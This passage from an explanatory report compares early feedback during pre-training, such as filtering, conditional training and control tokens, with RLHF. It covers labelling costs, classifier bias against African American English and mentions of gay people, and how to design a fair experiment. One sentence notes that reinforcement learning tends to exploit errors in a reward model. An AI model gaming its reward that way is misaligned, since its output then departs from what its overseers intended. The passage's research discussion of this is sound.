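The image model also made about 32 passes over its 16 million images, whereas language models usually train on most of their text far fewer times. A label may help more once a model has already learned the obvious things from an example. Dufour and colleagues and both EPFL studies each used only one model size, so their results can't show how a larger model would affect any saving.

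For a developer who wants a language model to learn faster, web addresses are probably better labels than quality ratings. Most web text already comes with its address, and addresses did at least as well as ratings in both EPFL studies.

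## How much human judgement early feedback needs and what errors it carries

RLHF needs tens or hundreds of thousands of human comparisons, while a pre-training corpus may hold hundreds of millions of documents. A classifier or language model therefore does most of the judging in early feedback, and its mistakes affect everything the model being trained learns from.

### The cost of reading the corpus

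Take a corpus of 500 million documents, about as many as Minder and colleagues scored for their persona experiment. Suppose the average document has 1,000 tokens, and a person reads 300 tokens a minute, works 2,000 hours a year and costs $20 an hour.

| Documents read | Readers per document | Hours | Working years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 million | 1 | 27.8 million | 13,900 | $556 million |
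| 1% (5 million) | 1 | 278,000 | 139 | $5.6 million |
| 1% (5 million) | 3 | 833,000 | 417 | $16.7 million |
| 10,000 | 3 | 1,670 | 0.8 | $33,000 |

Skimming each document for half a minute would cut the cost of reading 1% of the documents once to about $830,000, but a skimmer could easily miss a phone number near the end of a long page. At the same rate of pay, the 33,000 rankings by Ouyang and colleagues' contractors would have cost about $110,000 if each took ten minutes.

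If people read 1% of the corpus, the developer would also need a model to rate the rest. Training that model takes far fewer examples. Maini and colleagues trained their safety classifier on 10,000, and having three people label each one would have cost $33,000, about as much as one of Tice and colleagues' training runs. A developer could therefore afford to have people label a classifier's training examples, though not the whole corpus. Maini and colleagues describe their examples as "expert-annotated" in one place but attribute the labels to GPT-4 elsewhere.

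The saving from AI writers is even larger. Tice and colleagues put the cost of a billion synthetic tokens at about $500. A person writing 1,000 tokens an hour would need a million hours to produce as many, which would cost $20 million.

Using AI also spares people from reading abusive text. Annotators for *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, a DeepMind study, had about an hour of training, including a module on well-being. They could switch to other work or opt out, and some did.

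### Where people remain

People still write the standard, read samples and check the AI judge. Maini and colleagues tested several language models as judges on 128 random web pages, and the Llama models often gave a 4 or 5 for harm to pages that human reviewers had scored 0. Llama 3.1 8B gave a 4 to a light-hearted article about a student's robotic sunglasses, which joked about the earth ending in "a merciful ball of fire". The stated reason was that the article suggested self-harm and radiation exposure. A smaller Llama model gave a 3 to a local climate forecast, and the stated reason was financial advice. The researchers chose Qwen 2.5-7B instead.

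Checking a sample of 128 pages can reveal that a judge is often wrong, but will usually miss errors limited to a rare kind of text. According to the DeepMind study, African American English makes up about 0.07% of the documents in C4, so a random sample of 128 would contain none of it about 91% of the time.

Maini and colleagues then tested their classifiers on a larger set of pages. Qwen and the small trained classifier made a stronger filter together than either did alone. Older tools, including the profanity checker used to filter the Pile, did very poorly. But the correct answers in this test came from GPT-4o-mini, so the test measures how well the classifiers agree with another AI system. If GPT-4o-mini is biased against a dialect, a classifier with the same bias would not score lower for it.

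### Classifiers and minority groups

Bias against African American English is the best-documented error of this kind. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for offensiveness. The first classifier flagged as offensive 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English and 9.0% of those in English more typical of white Americans. The second wrongly flagged 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive. Perspective API gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a 95% chance of being toxic and "I saw him yesterday" 6%.

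The bias did not show in overall accuracy. The first classifier correctly labelled 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and only 87.5% of the others. This was possible because the collection began with a search for terms associated with hate speech, and crowdworkers had labelled most of its tweets offensive. Perspective could have a similar bias despite the 0.97 correlation with human ratings that Prabhumoye and colleagues cite, because a rare dialect has little effect on an average.

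The bias came partly from the human labels. In a separate experiment, Sap and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets, scoring 1 if a tweet could offend anyone, 0.5 for maybe and 0 for no. Tweets in African American English averaged 0.55. When the instructions mentioned the dialect or the author's likely race, the average fell to 0.44. Better instructions can therefore reduce the bias with little extra work. However, three quarters of the workers were white, and a different group might have started from different ratings.

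Late methods have the same problem. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of making a finished GPT-2 model less toxic. One steers the model away from text that a classifier rates as toxic. It made perplexity 2.1 times as high on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, and 4.3 times as high on harmless tweets that mentioned groups such as gay people or Muslims. Some of the damage came from applying a classifier trained on news-site comments to tweets, but that doesn't explain the gap between the two sets. With another method, stronger detoxification widened the gap between dialects. Perplexity on African American English was about three times that on white-aligned English at the start and almost 400 times at the strongest setting.

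Xu and colleagues expected models trained with control codes to have similar biases. The toxicity scorer that Korbak and colleagues used for conditional training was trained on the same collection of comments. It was a version of Detoxify called "unbiased", but we can't tell from an average toxicity score whether it treated dialects fairly. Their threshold for "good" sentences was so strict that a classifier that gave slightly higher toxicity scores to sentences containing the word "gay" could keep nearly all of them out of the "good" group. Conditional training made the model's writing less varied, but the measure used doesn't show which kinds of text became rarer.

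The DeepMind study gives the most direct evidence on pre-training because it trained 1.4-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered text. The strictest filter raised the loss to about that of a model a third the size trained on unfiltered text. The model trained on unfiltered text predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but filtering raised the loss more on text about women than on text about men. Filtering also raised the loss more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in white-aligned English. Among the ethnic groups tested, the loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted especially well.

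Human raters agreed that filtering made the models less toxic. But after the researchers applied strong measures, the raters judged most of the remaining text that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. For the model with the strictest filter, about 30% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the automatic score further might mostly have removed harmless mentions of gay people.

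### How an error affects the whole corpus

A filter with the error rates of Sap and colleagues' first classifier would keep 53.7% of inoffensive text in African American English and 91% of other inoffensive text. If the dialect made up 0.07% of the inoffensive text before filtering, it would make up about 0.04% afterwards. A web filter may have quite different error rates, but if it keeps a smaller share of inoffensive text in the dialect than of other inoffensive text, the model can learn less about the dialect. More training on the same filtered text wouldn't restore what is missing.

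Random errors would weaken the distinction the model learns between good and bad text, but they wouldn't teach it to associate any particular group with bad text. Suppose 10% of a corpus is bad and the classifier gets one label in ten wrong, regardless of content. About 1.2% of the text labelled "good" would then be bad. Collecting more labels from the same biased source can reduce the classifier's random errors, but not its bias.

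Conditional training limits the damage from wrongly flagged text because it keeps that text in the training data. The model still learns the dialect, although it will tend to avoid using it when asked for "good" text. Post-training examples could correct that tendency more easily than they could teach a dialect the model had hardly read.

Errors in a reward model used after pre-training are easier to fix, but reinforcement learning is more likely to exploit them. Feedback during pre-training is therefore less likely to turn a small scoring error into strange behaviour, but more likely to leave gaps that take a lot of work to fill.

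Sharing a classifier also spreads its errors. Maini and colleagues released theirs hoping it would become a de facto standard for choosing pre-training text. If many developers adopted it, their models would have the same gaps, and comparing the models would not reveal them.

### Changing the standard later

Even an accurate classifier applies somebody's standard. Ouyang and colleagues said that InstructGPT followed the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than human values in general. Replacing such a standard takes much more work if it shaped the whole corpus than if it was introduced during post-training.

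People disagree enough about how an AI system should behave to make this a practical problem. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed short written answers to that question from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Those who asked for truth meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted every side of an argument, and others wanted unpopular views that they thought AI systems suppressed.

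Other wishes conflicted. Of the people who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. Of those who mentioned guardrails, 65% were in favour and 23% were against. The sample was English-speaking crowdworkers, with little coverage of poorer countries, and people who left out a value didn't necessarily reject it. Two researchers who coded the same answers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The percentages are therefore rough, but the answers clearly conflict.

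Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale criticize RLHF, which combines everyone's choices into one reward. Their criticism applies at least as well to a "good" label set by one threshold, or to a single constitution used to annotate a corpus. People's comparisons also may not match what they say they want. When the researchers checked 50 of the participants' conversations with AI systems, they found two cases where the user had chosen the answer with the most factual mistakes.

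One possible answer to the problem of revision is to use control tokens, which leave the choice of behaviour open until someone uses the model. This suits a common preference in the study for one behaviour by default and another on request, such as no abusive language unless the user asks for it. A developer could also label several qualities separately, as Dufour and colleagues did for images, so that one user could ask for expert consensus and another for a range of views. But users can choose only among the qualities that the developer labelled. Someone who disagrees with where the classifier draws the line still needs new labels, and users can also choose badly.

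Midtraining is more flexible because a developer can write new documents and repeat only that stage. Different groups could train their own versions from a shared base model, much as Ouyang and colleagues suggested for fine-tuning. Waiting until midtraining would lose any benefits specific to starting early, which in Minder and colleagues' experiment included better choices on unfamiliar dilemmas. A reasonable compromise is to use early feedback for standards unlikely to change, such as not leaking private addresses, and leave contested ones for later.

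### A fair comparison with RLHF

No experiment described so far has compared early feedback with RLHF using equal human hours, equal computation and the same tests. Most studies of early feedback compared it with other uses of next-token training or with DPO.

It would be fairly easy to give both approaches the same number of human hours. If each ranking took ten minutes, 5,000 hours would produce 30,000 rankings, about as many as InstructGPT used. At the reading speed assumed above, three people could rate each of 30,000 documents in the same time, three times as many documents as Maini and colleagues' classifier learned from. The total should include time spent writing standards, prompts and example answers. AI judges make human hours harder to count, because models such as GPT-4o-mini have already learned from a great deal of human feedback. Both approaches should therefore use the same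 AI judge, or neither should use one.

Equal computation depends on the size of the model. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token and parameter as reading a text to score it, so

computation for scoring ÷ computation for pre-training ≈ n/(3N)

where n is the size of the scorer and N the size of the model, if both read the same text once. In Korbak and colleagues' toxicity experiment the two were the same size, so scoring would have added about a third. A 7-billion-parameter scorer takes about 1.4 times as much computation as training a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but only 1.3% as much as training one the size of GPT-3. InstructGPT's post-training took about 1.8% of GPT-3's pre-training computation, so at that size the two approaches would cost about the same. In small experiments, the model without early feedback should get the difference back as extra training.

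An experiment comparing early feedback with RLHF would need at least four versions of a model: one with neither, one with early feedback, one with RLHF, and one that splits the same number of human hours between the two. All should have the same supervised fine-tuning. People, rather than a classifier used in training, should grade the answers without knowing which version wrote them. The tests should cover ability, needless refusals, unfamiliar situations and several dialects, and the researchers should repeat them after further training on unrelated material. They could then change one part of the standard and measure how many human hours and how much computation each version needs to meet the new one, because a single round of testing doesn't measure how hard a model's values are to revise.
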